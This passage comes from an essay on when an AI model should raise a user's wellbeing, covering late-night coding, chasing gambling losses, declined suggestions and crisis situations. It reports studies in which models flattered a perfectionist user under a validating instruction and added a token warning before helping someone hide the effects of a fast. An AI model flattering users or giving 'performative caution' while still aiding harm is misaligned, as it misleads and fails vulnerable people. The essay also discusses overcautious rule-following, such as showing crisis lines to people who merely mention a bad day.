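For adults, all this favours raising wellbeing when the current conversation shows clear signs of difficulty, and making an opt-in offer when someone starts using the assistant. Both policies use the assistant's ability to understand language, and neither treats a long session as a problem in itself. But they will miss people who hide their difficulties. Fixed prompts would reach those people, but probably wouldn't help enough of them to justify interrupting everyone else.

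### Choosing the moment

The same remark can be welcome at one moment and irritating at another, as the complaints about the water-bottle pet showed. Conversations have many natural pauses in which an assistant can speak, such as when the tests pass, the essay is finished or the user says thanks. Waiting for such a pause lowers r and c and may raise e.

An assistant can suggest stopping at a sensible moment and still misjudge what the user needs. Shah, Lalwani and colleagues (2026), in *Informing Robot Wellbeing Coach Design through Longitudinal Analysis of Human-AI Dialogue*, analysed 4,352 messages between 38 university students and an AI wellbeing coach over one week. In one exchange, the coach praised a student's progress and asked whether they were ready to wind down. The student said no, because working now would spare them stress for the rest of the week.

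Students in this study adjusted or rejected the coach's suggestions in 5.8% of their messages and accepted them in 4.9%. One aimed for 180 minutes of intense exercise a week instead of 30. Another objected that finishing assignments by 9 p.m. put them under pressure. Shah and colleagues recommend treating such replies as engagement and responding by offering an alternative or acknowledging the person's constraints. This is sensible advice, though the study did not test whether following it improves wellbeing. The students had also volunteered to talk to a coach, and the researchers had screened out people with more severe symptoms of depression.

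Shah and colleagues also suggest that people open up when they feel in control of a conversation, so those would be good times to raise a personal subject. Their evidence is that students who disclosed emotions also tended to make their own choices and take the initiative. But 37 of the 38 students did each of those things at some point in the week, so almost any other behaviour would have overlapped with them. A company could test which moments work by randomly showing the same remark either immediately or at the next pause in the task, then comparing what people do.

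### A programmer at 2 a.m.

Suppose a programmer has been fixing a bug for five hours and it is two in the morning. The assistant should fix the bug and not bring up the programmer's wellbeing. The only signs of a problem are the hour and the length of the session. A night shift, a deadline, a wrong time zone setting or a preference for working at night could explain them, so the chance of harm is far below 5%.

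It would be different if the programmer wrote that they had slept three hours a night all week and kept breaking things they had already fixed, because they would have raised the matter themselves and it would bear on the work. The assistant should still answer the technical question first. Once the tests pass, it could add, "This is a safe place to stop. I can write down what's left so you can pick it up tomorrow." This offer makes stopping easier, much as the Norwegian callers helped customers change a limit during the call, and it gives no opinion on how the programmer lives. If the programmer carries on, the assistant should too, and it should not bring up sleep that night unless they mention it again.

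A warning about the work itself needs less justification than a comment on the user's wellbeing. If a programmer is about to delete a live database, the assistant should point out the danger and suggest a backup, whether or not the programmer is tired.

Lalwani and Salam also included a case in which an assistant should speak up. Their invented user was rewriting an assignment for the tenth time at 3 a.m., had cancelled plans with friends and considered anything short of perfect a failure. Under the strongly validating instruction, most models praised the user's "unwavering commitment to excellence" and polished the assignment again. The tenth rewrite, the cancelled plans and the fear of failure justify speaking up, while the late hour matters little. The most useful comment may be an honest judgement that the ninth version was good enough to hand in.

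### A user who mentions chasing losses

Another user asks for help with a staking plan for the weekend's football and says they need to win back what they lost last week. Chasing losses (gambling more to recover money already lost) is a recognised symptom of gambling disorder, so the assistant should raise the concern in the same reply.

Under the rule, the case for speaking is clear here. If the chance of harm is 50%, B is 100 and both costs are 1, speaking is worthwhile as long as it helps more than one in 50 of the people at risk. The sign is also specific. The assistant has to rule out a novelist or someone joking about a five-pound bet with a friend, but it can usually do so from the rest of the conversation.

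The reply should first answer the question by explaining that no staking plan can turn bets with a built-in disadvantage into a way to recover money. It could then ask, "You mentioned winning back last week's losses. Do you know roughly how much you've lost this month?" Like the question in the motivational calls, this lets users compare their losses with what they can afford. If they want to change something, the assistant can help them set a lower limit, block gambling payments through their bank, exclude themselves from a site or find a support service. It should complete as much of this with them as it can, because customers in the British bank trial rarely followed up on their own.

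The assistant shouldn't write the recovery plan and put a warning on top. Lalwani and Salam call this "performative caution". In one of their examples, a model briefly noted the physical risks of a three-day fast, then spent the rest of its reply explaining how to get through it and hide the tiredness at work. Adults may bet as they like, and the assistant can respect that by explaining odds, answering questions about the matches and leaving the decision to the user. It can do all of this without pretending that a losing plan is sound.

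If the user says they don't want to discuss it, the assistant should say once that it can help later, then drop the subject. It should raise the subject again only if something new comes up, such as a loan, a secret kept from a partner or a plan to bet the rent. If the user shows signs of despair, the assistant should follow the guidance on imminent danger below.

### A user who has declined one suggestion

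If a user turns down an assistant's suggestion to take a break, the assistant should not bring it up again, even if the user is still there an hour later.

A refusal may lower p, especially if the user gave a good reason, as the student who wanted a calmer week did. It almost certainly lowers e, because the user has already considered and rejected the idea, and it raises r, because repetition feels more like pressure. If e fell from 0.2 to 0.05 and r rose from 1 to 3, the threshold would go from 5% to 33%, and another hour of work is not enough evidence to cross it.

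If the user refuses, the assistant should acknowledge this briefly and move on to the next piece of work. It shouldn't sound hurt or ask the user to justify the choice. If the user objected to a detail and not to the idea, the assistant can offer one alternative, such as stopping at eleven when the user says that stopping at nine would make them anxious. It should drop the subject if the user just says "no thanks".

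After a user declines a wellbeing suggestion, the assistant should raise it again only if it learns something new. If a user turns down a break at ten and writes at midnight that their chest hurts, the assistant can bring it up again, but it shouldn't do so just because the user is still typing. If the assistant has a memory, it should also apply the refusal to similar situations on later days. Otherwise users would have to turn down the same suggestion every evening, and would soon learn to dismiss it without reading it. Users should be able to see and delete the record of their refusal.

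Some people will refuse help that they badly need, and this policy will fail them. Both companies have accepted this in principle as a consequence of leaving decisions to users. Repeating a suggestion would make sense only if repetition changed people's behaviour, and there is no good evidence that it does.

### Imminent danger

When someone's life may be at immediate risk, an assistant shouldn't weigh each remark in this way. The benefit of preventing a death is so large that even a small chance of helping justifies speaking. If B were 10,000 and speaking helped only one person in 100, the threshold with ordinary costs would be 1%. Death is also irreversible, and a person in crisis may make a choice they would reject a day later.

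An intention to die, an overdose or violence in progress calls for a fixed procedure, because errors are so harmful that the assistant's behaviour must be predictable and easy to check. Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer judgement to rules, but they think clear rules make most sense under those conditions. The assistant should ask directly whether the person is safe now, give them an emergency number or crisis line that works where they are, and stay in the conversation.

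The usual rule about refusals only partly applies if the person declines to call. The assistant shouldn't drop the matter, though repeating the number in every reply is unlikely to help. It can ask what makes calling difficult, whether somebody could be with them tonight, and whether they can put distance between themselves and anything they might use to harm themselves. It should check on their safety again even if they change the subject, and give the number again if the danger grows.

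An assistant must not apply this procedure to ordinary sadness. Because the stakes are high, a company could decide to show a crisis line to anyone who mentions a bad day, though almost none of those people would be in crisis. Askell and Carlsmith warn against training Claude to follow a rule such as always recommending professional help when emotional topics come up. They fear that it would learn to care more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. Someone grieving for a parent usually needs a thoughtful reply. If the assistant can't tell whether a remark such as "I can't do this any more" refers to a job or to life, it should ask.
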